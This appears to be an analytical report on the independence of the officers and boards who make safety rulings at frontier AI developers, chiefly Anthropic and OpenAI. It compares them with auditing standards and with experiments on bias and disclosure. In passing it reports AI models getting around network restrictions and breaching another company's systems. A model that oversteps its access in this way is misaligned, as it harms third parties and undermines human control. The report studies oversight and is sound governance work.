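# Independence and conflicts of interest of the people who make safety decisions at frontier AI developers

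## The safety decisions and the people named to make them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, each of which has published a safety framework, a policy that explains how the company assesses severe risks from its models and what safeguards those risks call for. For example, a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer networks, or speed up AI research past the point where people can supervise it.

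The frameworks assign particular officers, staff groups and board committees to judge whether a model is dangerous in one of these ways and whether the company may continue with it. Most of these people work for the company that hopes to sell the model, so money, career or loyalty could sway a judgement that they owe to the public as well as to their employer. How much that matters depends on what they decide and who can overrule them.

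### Thresholds and rulings

Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks.

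The framework's central device is the threshold, a level of dangerous capability or risk at which it calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Another covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to design a new chemical or biological weapon. The other two cover AI systems placed where they could carry out serious sabotage, and AI systems that automate research.

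OpenAI's original framework (OpenAI, 2023) scored each model from low to critical in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower. The company still uses an altered version of the scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of September 2026, announced that the model Astra was the first from OpenAI to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

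This design requires three decisions about whether the model has crossed a threshold, whether the safeguards suffice and, given both answers, whether the company should train further, use the model internally, release it or pause. Anthropic adds a different kind of judgement to the third decision, because its published risk assessments must also explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

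Deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold can depend more on judgment than on measurement. Anthropic considers its automated-research threshold met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and if automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling. When Anthropic (2026) ruled in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier form of this threshold, it conceded that the ruling took assessments "more subjective than we would like". By August, Anthropic was putting the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and the evaluation nonprofit METR had calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed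 that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models. (The source is again Zinner, in a newsletter that credits a bot as co-author but quotes the securities filing directly.) Two careful readers of the same data could have reached different conclusions in August, and the interests of the person deciding can influence a judgment that close.

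### One model, from test results to release

Suppose Anthropic has trained a new model, and early tests suggest it could guide a biology undergraduate through making a known pathogen. The next steps depend on the procedure for Risk Reports, the documents in which Anthropic describes its models' dangers and its reasons for going ahead.

Anthropic's subject-matter experts run the tests, assess the risk and draft the report. Colleagues then look for gaps and weak methods, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. All of these people make recommendations but have no vote. The drafters still have a good deal of influence, because people higher up may never consider a danger that the drafters underrate.

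The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to approve any development or deployment plans that rest on it. For our pathogen model, they would have to be satisfied with the safeguards Anthropic plans for this threshold, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on which trusted users may bypass them, and security measures. The policy calls for both to approve, so on a plain reading either can block approval. Anthropic does not say in the policy what happens if they disagree.

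The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) become involved only after the approval, when the chief executive and the RSO promptly send them the decision, the report and the internal comments. The trust's trustees should have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust can elect a majority of the board. The policy gives the board no vote on a normal Risk Report, though the board could presumably still intervene through its ordinary authority over management.

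The one exception applies when Anthropic concedes that the risk from AI systems across the industry is high, but argues that its own model adds little to it because rivals' models are available anyway. If that argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. This is a real check on the argument that a company in a race could most easily abuse. But Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether the argument has played a "major role", and it lists judgement calls on interpreting the policy among the RSO's duties. The two people whose decision the board would review therefore have considerable influence over whether the review happens. The trustees and directors do see the report afterwards, and could object that they should have had a vote.

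Risk Reports appear every three to six months. If a model is ready between two reports, the RSO decides whether to approve it as part of the officer's standing duties. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If the company concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days from that conclusion to publish the analysis, which can therefore appear after the model is already in use. The next Risk Report must cover how the company made such internal decisions.

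Outside reviewers can give their views but cannot block a decision. Anthropic must commission a full external review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Our pathogen model would not trigger one by itself. The LTBT can request a review in any case, and the choice of reviewer requires its approval.

Anthropic's policy has less power to force a pause than it did in 2023, so more depends on the judgment of the people applying it. The company now commits to delay only for models past the automated-research threshold, and only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor or strong evidence that all the competitors at that level can make a strong case that their models are safe. Otherwise, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. Its reason is that a careful developer who stops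 alone may leave careless ones to set the pace.

At OpenAI the same model would go through more reviews, but the company describes less precisely who is responsible for each. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review between research and internal use, and another before public release. Staff may take the resulting determinations to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of employees who review findings on capabilities and safeguards and advise the leadership, which makes the decision. Because this referral is optional, the SAG may see only some of the cases, which would give it less influence than if it saw them all. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, oversees the process and can require OpenAI to halt a release.

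OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same publication. For independence, the relevant question is who has the authority to give that order.

### Who advises, who decides, who can veto

The table sets out the formal position at the two companies with the fullest public record.

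| Developer | Body or officer | Status of members | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Subject-matter experts | Staff | Advise: test models and draft the Risk Report |
| Anthropic | RSO | Staff | Decides on Risk Reports with the CEO; approves development and deployment decisions |
| Anthropic | CEO | Executive | Decides on Risk Reports with the RSO |
| Anthropic | Board | Directors | Hears of decisions afterwards; veto where the argument from rivals' risk plays a major role; approves changes to the policy |
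| Anthropic | LTBT | Outside trustees | Same veto as the board; can call for external review; approves the reviewers |
| OpenAI | SAG | Staff | Advises |
| OpenAI | Leadership | Executives | Decides |
| OpenAI | SSC | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | Oversees; can require a halt to a release |

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A few weeks later, it still ruled on Astra under the existing framework. In 2023 OpenAI gave the testing beneath the SAG to a dedicated Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had dissolved the team, but OpenAI denied it in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

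The other developers have mostly described this function more briefly. In their 2025 frameworks, Google DeepMind sent its plans for responding to a dangerous capability to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, for approval. Meta left the decision to senior decision-makers, Microsoft to executive officers or their delegates, and Amazon to its senior leadership, while xAI referred to "risk owners" within the company. All five frameworks left the decision with people inside the company. Because developers revise such documents often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), these frameworks are a better guide to the general design than to who decides today.

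The damage from a conflict of interest depends on whether the person advises, decides or holds a veto. An adviser with a stake in the release can shade the evidence, but a decider who suspects this can ask for a second opinion, if another source exists and the decider wants to consult it. A conflicted decider is harder to correct because the advice is not binding. Even if the SAG were wholly impartial, the leadership could still overrule it. A director who would rather not delay a launch can decline to use the veto, and outsiders may never learn that there was a reason to use it.

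### What a ruling can cost

Anthropic notes that work on its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The most direct commercial effect is delay. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to raise its safety and security standards first. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that he called this substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the same announcement as a pause in general releases, which would hurt sales immediately, whereas a late start to training hurts them some months later.

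ETV Bharat put Anthropic's annual revenue at $47 billion in May 2026, or about $5.4 billion every six weeks. By delaying a release, Anthropic would risk slower growth and the loss of customers to a rival with a newer model, but not that whole sum, since its existing models would keep selling. According to the same report, which relies on unnamed sources, OpenAI's annual revenue rose from $24 billion to about $40 billion in under eight months, with much of the increase coming in the five weeks after it released GPT-5.6. If that is even roughly right, a person who delays a major release by a month also delays billions of dollars in revenue.

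Safeguards cost money even when they cause no delay. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Safeguards also interrupt research. After one of its models got around network restrictions in September 2026, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said of the tightened rules that people could not continue their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

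The effect on a company's valuation is harder to determine. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI was worth $852 billion at its latest share buyback and was preparing for a stock-market listing at up to $1 trillion, so even a small loss of investor confidence would reduce its value by a large sum. But Anthropic's newly listed shares were up 8%, at $99, around the time it announced its delay, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cites the Financial Times. One day's price proves little about why the shares rose, but it counts against assuming that every pause makes shareholders poorer.

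A lenient ruling can also be expensive. OpenAI paused deployment-focused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, amid concern over Astra and after another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company bears the cost of a strict ruling within weeks and can see it in its accounts, but the harm from a lenient ruling may never occur, and if it does, much of it may fall on people outside the company.

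## What independence means and how conflicts bias judgement

A safety officer who would lose money from a strict ruling may still rule strictly, even if outsiders have good reason to suspect bias. Auditors have distinguished between actual bias and reasonable suspicion of it for decades, because companies pay the firms that check their accounts while investors and lenders rely on the result.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

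The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a global ethics code for accountants. *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), the rulebook of the London-based accountancy body ACCA, reproduces the 2025 edition. The code divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, which American regulators call independence in fact, is a state of mind that lets a person reach a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a "reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the person's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

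The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires the auditors of listed companies to be independent both in fact and in appearance, as its *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) restates. Under its general standard (quoted in CAQ, 2021), the SEC will not recognise an auditor as independent if the auditor is not capable of objective and impartial judgement, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they are not. An auditor who is capable of such judgement can therefore still fail the standard if a reasonable investor would conclude otherwise.

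The third party in the IESBA code is imaginary. This person need not be an accountant, but has enough knowledge and experience to assess the accountant's conclusion impartially, and weighs everything the accountant knew, or should have known, at the time. This definition excludes someone who distrusts anyone on a company's payroll, as well as an investor who has not read the documents.

The test is harder to apply to a safety officer at an AI developer, because a real member of the public seldom knows how many shares the officer holds, who sets the officer's bonus or who designed the tests behind a ruling. The code also requires accountants to apply the test to themselves by imagining what the outsider would think. Experiments on bias suggest that people are poor at seeing their own position as a stranger would.

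Auditors must appear independent as well as be independent, because outsiders cannot observe their state of mind. A risk assessment can read the same whether or not its author wanted the model to pass. The SEC argues that investors who doubt the auditor will rely less on the accounts, even if the accounts are correct. It cites the Supreme Court, which held in 1984 that accurate financial statements were not enough and that "the public must also perceive them as being accurate".

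Cook (1950), speaking as a commissioner of the SEC, gave a better reason for the appearance rule than public relations. He argued that the influences on an accountant's judgement are subtle, and that they are most dangerous when the accountant does not notice them. He called guarding the public against this "unconscious bias" by far the most important purpose of the SEC's rules on who may act as an auditor. If he was right, an officer's sincere assurance of impartiality is weak evidence, because the officer cannot see the bias either. A rule about circumstances at least covers something other people can check.

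### The five threats

The code groups threats to objectivity into five types. The definitions below paraphrase the code, and the examples apply them to an AI developer.

| Threat | What could go wrong | Example from a safety officer's work |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the person's judgement | An officer rules on a release a month before employees may sell their shares |
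| Self-review | The person fails to judge properly some earlier work, their own or a colleague's, on which the ruling relies | An officer who designed a filter against weapons questions rules on whether the filter suffices |
| Advocacy | The person promotes the employer's position so far that objectivity suffers | An officer who has assured legislators that a model is safe receives test results that suggest otherwise |
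| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the person too sympathetic, or too accepting of someone's work | An officer accepts a thin test report because a trusted colleague of ten years wrote it |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the person from acting objectively | An officer softens a finding after an executive hints at replacing the safety team |

The definition of self-review also includes reviewing work by anyone else in the same organisation. On that reading, every safety officer who relies on tests by the company's own staff faces this threat to some degree. The advocacy threat is narrower, because the code lets employees promote their employer's legitimate goals as long as they say nothing false or misleading. An officer may therefore defend the company in public without necessarily becoming unfit to judge its models.

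An accountant who finds a threat too serious has three options: remove the interest or relationship that causes it, add a safeguard that reduces it to an acceptable level, or decline the work. Under the code, accountants should also consider the combined effect of several threats, which matters for people who face all five in mild form.

### How a role changes what people believe

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people who have taken a side can then judge impartially. They first tested 139 working auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, who had five years' experience on average. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases about accounting questions that the official rules did not clearly answer. The researchers told half of the auditors that the company in the case had hired them to audit it, and the other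 half that they were working for an outside investor considering an investment in the company.

The auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. If the role had made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 4% of the time. The company's auditors also favoured it slightly more when giving their own views on the right accounting, but that difference could be due to chance.

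The eight-point gap is modest, but it appeared even though no real client, fee or career depended on the answers and the auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent forms were titled "Auditor independence and bias". The researchers had picked cases in which the right answer was open to dispute. Some rulings on AI models are at least as disputable, such as Anthropic's in August 2026 on its automated-research threshold.

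The second experiment tested whether people come to believe the position that their role requires. The researchers recruited 112 people, with an average age of 24, through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. They put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. Everyone read the same information about a company that was for sale. The advisers first advised their clients on its value. Then each adviser gave the experimenter a private valuation. The researchers told the advisers to be as impartial as possible in this valuation and promised them an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure. The panel, eight professors of accounting and finance, had valued the company at $14 million.

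The sellers' advisers still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, when they gave their valuations in private and could earn money for accuracy. Some advisers earned a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped that the client would reward them afterwards. These arrangements made no significant difference to the private valuations. Even the advisers on a flat fee, who gained nothing from their client's success, gave valuations that favoured their client.

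In a third experiment, also with 112 people, the researchers paid every adviser the flat fee and varied how well the advisers knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes chatting with them about home towns and hobbies. The split appeared again, at $16.5 million for the sellers' advisers and $11.3 million for the buyers'. Advisers who never met their clients seemed to favour them less, but the difference was too small for the researchers to be confident of it.

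The advisers were partly aware of their bias. Those in the second experiment rated the influence of their role at 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, but they estimated its effect in dollars poorly. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, when those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In the third experiment, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were.

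These results fit an earlier theory of "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), which explains why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. The results also raise doubts about asking a safety officer to correct for bias by being careful, because the advisers corrected far too little even with a warning, a reason to be accurate and some awareness of the problem.

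The experiments support the view that a fixed salary does not remove all bias, because taking someone's side can bias a person who earns nothing by it. They do not show that money hardly matters. The second experiment had 56 advisers spread over three pay arrangements, about 19 for each, and the sums were a few dollars. A safety officer's shares may be worth more than the officer's house, and studies of real pay packages are better evidence on the effect of such sums. The experiments also left out much that might protect judgement in a real job, including professional reputation, colleagues who check the reasoning and the knowledge that a mistake could hurt people.

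Loyalties can also bias judgement towards strictness. An officer who joined a developer out of fear of what AI might do, and whose closest colleagues share that fear, has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result as dangerous. The code's phrase "financial or other interest" is broad enough to include this.

### Why disclosure may not help

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. A developer could publish that its safety officer owns shares in the company and let readers take that into account. However, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse.

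Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes how the researchers had 147 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates play either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned money by guessing its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to an estimator. In one version, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed high, and estimators were told this in only one of the two.

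| What the adviser gained from | Average advice | Adviser's own private estimate | Estimator's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $15.62 | $5.25 |
| A high guess, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.79 | $5.14 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $16.95 | $6.69 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. The conflict of interest raised the values advisers suggested by almost $4, and disclosing it raised them by another $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict appeared to trust the advice less, but they did not discount it nearly enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their estimates were less accurate than those of estimators who did not know about the conflict.

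Cain gives two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. They may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel that exaggerating is acceptable once the listener has been warned, which he calls moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in further experiments.

This failing differs from the one in the company valuations. The advisers' private estimates of the jars barely differed between the three versions, so most of the advisers seem to have knowingly given advice they didn't believe. At an AI developer, an officer might come to believe that a model is safe after months of working towards its release, or might privately doubt it and write a reassuring report anyway. Removing the officer's shares would help more with the second problem than the first.

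The coin experiment has weaknesses. Its subjects were students playing for a few dollars, with no professional reputation at stake. They also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the true value. Cain's dissertation reports a second study meant to address some of these problems. In it, 261 people kept the same partner for four rounds and estimated the sale prices of local houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advice averaged about $204,000 when advisers gained from accuracy, $236,000 when they had a hidden conflict and $255,000 when they had to disclose the conflict in their own handwriting.

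Other researchers have tested whether the effect survives outside such simple set-ups. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, examined whether penalties could offset the harm. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, concede that the experimental results conflict and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and norms soften the effect. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the point is fair because a biased safety assessment seldom looks like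 a lie.

Competition between advisers does little to help at an AI developer, because outsiders cannot find another officer with the same access to an unreleased model. The estimators in Cain's experiment also lost money when they trusted inflated advice, so they had good reason to discount it. A chief executive who hopes to release a model has less reason to discount an officer's reassurance, even if the officer has disclosed a conflict of interest.

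Even so, the experiments are weak evidence for keeping conflicts secret. They tested disclosure to a person who could only adjust a guess. A board that learns that an officer owns shares can require the officer to sell them, or can give the decision to someone else.

### An officer with shares who reports to the head of research

Suppose a developer pays its safety officer a fixed salary with no bonus. She holds $2 million of the company's shares and reports to the head of research, whose team has just trained a new model. The model's test results are close to a threshold. If she rules that the model has crossed it, the release will slip by two months.

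Her self-interest is clear but hard to measure. If the delay took 3% off the share price, she would lose $60,000 on paper. But the price might not fall at all, and a serious accident later could cost her far more. Her fixed salary removes one reason to favour the release, although she still needs the job.

A self-review conflict arises when a decision-maker has to judge her own earlier work. Suppose she approved the safeguards for the previous model and the company plans to reuse them. To find them inadequate now, she might have to admit that she was wrong last time. If her own staff also ran the new tests, she would be relying on their work as well.

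Last month she told a group of large customers that the company's safeguards were the strongest in the industry. If she believed it, she did nothing improper, but a strict ruling would now embarrass her as well as the company, which creates a mild advocacy threat. Her five years of working beside the researchers who built the model create a familiarity threat. She knows they are careful people, which is useful evidence but could also lead her to stop checking too soon.

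Her reporting line creates the intimidation threat. The head of research wants the model released, writes her appraisal and could recommend replacing her. The threat exists even if he never mentions any of this, because the code counts perceived pressure as well as actual pressure. Evidence on how such reporting lines affect risk officers in other industries can help in judging how much weight to give this threat.

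She and the company could address most of these threats. She could sell the shares. The company could have her report to a board committee, and a colleague who had no part in the old safeguards could rule on them. She would still have her friendships with the researchers and her sense of being on the company's side. A sense of being on one side was enough to shift valuations among advisers paid a flat fee.

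A reasonable outsider who knew all these facts would probably doubt her impartiality, so she would fail the appearance test. She might still rule that the model has crossed the threshold, but because she fails the test, her word alone should not settle a close case.

### Whether an employee can be independent

All employees depend on their employer for pay, have colleagues and answer to someone who can dismiss them. A critic could therefore argue that no employee will pass the appearance test, so it cannot be used to distinguish a well-run developer from a badly run one.

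This is a correct objection to holding staff to the outside auditor's standard, which the IESBA code does not do. The code requires independence only of accountants in public practice, who sell their services to clients, and only when they carry out audits, reviews or similar work. It requires accountants employed by a company to be objective, and to try to identify threats to their objectivity and reduce them to an acceptable level. ACCA's edition lists examples of these threats, including a stake in the employer, incentive pay and the fear of dismissal over a disagreement. An employed accountant with shares in the company therefore has a threat to deal with, but is not automatically unfit for the job. In extreme cases, where nothing will reduce the threat enough, the code suggests that resignation might be appropriate.

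Internal auditing is a closer model. Internal auditors are usually employees, and they examine how well their own organisation manages its risks. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), treats objectivity as an unbiased attitude in the individual auditor, and independence as the audit function's freedom from conditions that threaten its ability to work without bias. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) now cover the two under separate principles, with independence in the part on governance, according to a guide by Wolters Kluwer (2024), a company that sells audit software.

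Under the previous edition, the head of internal audit needed direct and unrestricted access to senior management and the board, and could get it by reporting to both. In its guidance, the body's British and Irish affiliate, the Chartered IIA, refers to removing bias and conflicts "as far as possible" and expects audit teams to have proper resources. An employee can meet a standard like this, and an outsider can describe how an employee falls short of it.

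At AI developers, the outside auditor's standard suits people who do not work for the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar standard for outside firms that check developers' safety claims. It calls for disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the industry and audit work in either direction. It is also reasonable to ask trustees to hold no shares, since their value as a check depends on their being outsiders.

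A developer can apply the internal auditor's standard to its safety staff even though they are employees. The company should give the safety function a route to the board that bypasses the executives who want the release, and enough staff and access to do its work. Individual officers should declare their interests and not judge work they directed.

The internal audit model fits advisers better than decision-makers. Internal auditors give the board an opinion on how others have managed a risk, and OpenAI's SAG similarly advises the company's leadership. Anthropic's RSO makes decisions, so an internal auditor would audit the RSO's rulings. A decision-maker needs a second person who can block an approval and does not share the same interests. At Anthropic, that second person is the chief executive, who also answers for the company's revenue.

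## What company frameworks and laws require

Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's requires the people who make safety decisions about models to fully meet the independence standard for internal auditors. Anthropic has written a strict independence test, but it applies to outside reviewers, not to these decision-makers.

### Anthropic's officer and its outside reviewers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, describes the Responsible Scaling Officer as "a designated member of staff" and sets no other conditions for the role. It does not bar the officer from running a research team, owning shares or reporting to an executive who wants a model released. Nor does it require the officer to disclose any of this to the board or to step aside from decisions it affects. Anthropic may have such rules in its general staff policies, but they are not part of this public commitment.

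Besides approving development and deployment decisions, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, checks major contracts against it, oversees whether its implementation has enough resources, and receives staff reports of possible breaches. Someone with all these duties will sometimes have to judge their own work. If an employee complains that Anthropic read a threshold too loosely, the RSO who receives the complaint may also have drafted the threshold, interpreted it and approved the release that depended on that interpretation.

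Anthropic's policy lets staff send a report to at least one executive who does not work under the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The board also gets quarterly updates on all such reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate. The policy does not otherwise address the possibility that the RSO has a conflict of interest. It has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive, who shares the final decision on risk.

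Anthropic sets much stricter requirements for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. The table compares those requirements with the position of an RSO.

| Test for an external reviewer | Could an RSO meet it? |
|---|---|
| Significant expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can mislead | Yes |
| Incentives to be candid, which rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies | In part: the salary comes from Anthropic, but the officer may have a reputation in the wider field |
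| The reviewing organisation has no financial interest in Anthropic | No, because the officer's organisation is Anthropic |
| The individual has no financial interest in Anthropic | Only if the officer owns no shares and a salary does not count |
| Nobody above the individual in the reporting chain has a financial interest in Anthropic | Only if the officer reports to people without shares, such as the LTBT's trustees |
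| No relative, romantic partner or housemate at Anthropic | Yes, depending on the person |

Some of these tests make no sense for an employee, so it would be unfair to fault the RSO for failing them. But in the test on the reporting chain, Anthropic recognises that a reviewer with no financial stake could still be swayed by a boss who has one. An RSO who sold every share would face the same pressure from an executive who had kept theirs, and the policy has no rule about this pressure.

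An outside reviewer could also pass the tests despite having ties to Anthropic. Only relatives, partners and housemates count as close personal relationships, so a reviewer could be an old friend of the people who wrote the report. There is no waiting period, so someone who left Anthropic and sold their shares a month earlier could qualify. But Anthropic describes the financial and personal tests as a minimum, and the LTBT, which must approve each reviewer, could turn down a candidate who passed them.

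These rules have mattered more since Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its automated-research threshold. A model past that threshold must have a full external review if the public report omits important information. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that the omissions are important enough to require a review, so the trust does not need management to agree. Anthropic determines whether a particular model has crossed the threshold.

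The reviewers, who must have no stake in the company, receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. By then, the chief executive and the RSO, who are allowed to have a stake, have normally approved it. The reviewers have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says that it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

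Anthropic could defend applying independence tests to reviewers but not to the RSO. It wants reviewers' opinions to "carry significant weight" with the public and its own employees, and they would carry less if the reviewers owned shares in the company. The RSO is useful because he or she knows the company from within, and it would be hard to find someone with that knowledge who has no stake in it. This is a good reason not to hold the RSO to the reviewers' tests, but it does not explain why the policy has no lighter tests for the role. An RSO from inside the company could still declare financial interests to the board and let someone else rule on work he or she had directed.

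The policy relies instead on other people noticing a bad ruling. Anthropic must show each final Risk Report in full to at least 200 employees, and all staff with regular clearance see a version with minimal redactions. Until July, those staff were entitled to the full version. Anthropic changed this because some information relevant to its risk assessments was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. About once a year, it also has a third party check whether it followed its main procedures. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a biased ruling would pass if the company had followed every step.

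### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) as an "internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders". Its members come from different parts of the company, so by design they also hold other posts there. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the chair and the members, who serve renewable one-year terms. The framework calls for the group to provide a diversity of perspectives but has no rule on conflicts of interest, so the head of a product could sit on the SAG while it considered whether that product was safe to launch.

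Under this framework, the SAG approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. It also decides unclear cases about which models the framework covers, determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, and assesses whether the safeguards are enough. It can ask for independent expert opinions, although OpenAI does not define "independent" as Anthropic does for its reviewers.

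Two provisions limit the SAG's influence. The leadership can decide without it, and OpenAI says the SAG cannot "filibuster". The SAG must also try to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. Avoiding needless disruption is reasonable, but this means the advisers must consider disruption to the company before they give their advice. A chief executive who has to balance safety against delay would learn more from advisers who assessed only the danger.

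In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised the company's restructuring, called it a "watered-down version" of the older framework. The group also objected that the new document does not make the SAG responsible for determining threat models, whether thresholds have been crossed and whether safeguards suffice.

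The complaint is fair to the main text of the new framework. Its section on responsibility names no officers, only two companies: OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU code. The main text mentions the SAG only in passing. The SAG's recommendations inform OpenAI's reasons for accepting a risk, it may receive help from outside experts, and it is one of several bodies and officers that can propose changes to the framework.

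But the same section refers readers for more detail to an appendix of the older Preparedness Framework, under which the SAG assesses capabilities and remaining risk for every deployment that framework covers. This restores much of what the critics say is missing, though not the SAG's approval of threat models, which appears elsewhere in the older framework. OpenAI (2026) also wrote when announcing the new document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

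Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI faces penalties in California if it breaks the Frontier Governance Framework. If the cross-reference only points readers to more information, OpenAI could bypass the SAG without breaking that framework. The wording, "additional detail", does not make clear whether the cross-reference does more than that.

Anthropic also keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the documents it wrote to comply with laws such as California's. The policy, which Anthropic calls voluntary, sets out the RSO's duties.

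OpenAI's older framework, which the company has said it is rewriting, is also out of date. In September 2026, the critics observed that the April 2025 text still described OpenAI's former corporate structure. It also left out the SSC's power to require safeguards or halt a release, which OpenAI had accepted in its restructuring agreements. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it rated Astra Critical before doing so. The text sets no standard for Critical safeguards and instead requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified one. Without a written standard, more depends on the judgement of whoever decides that the safeguards are good enough.

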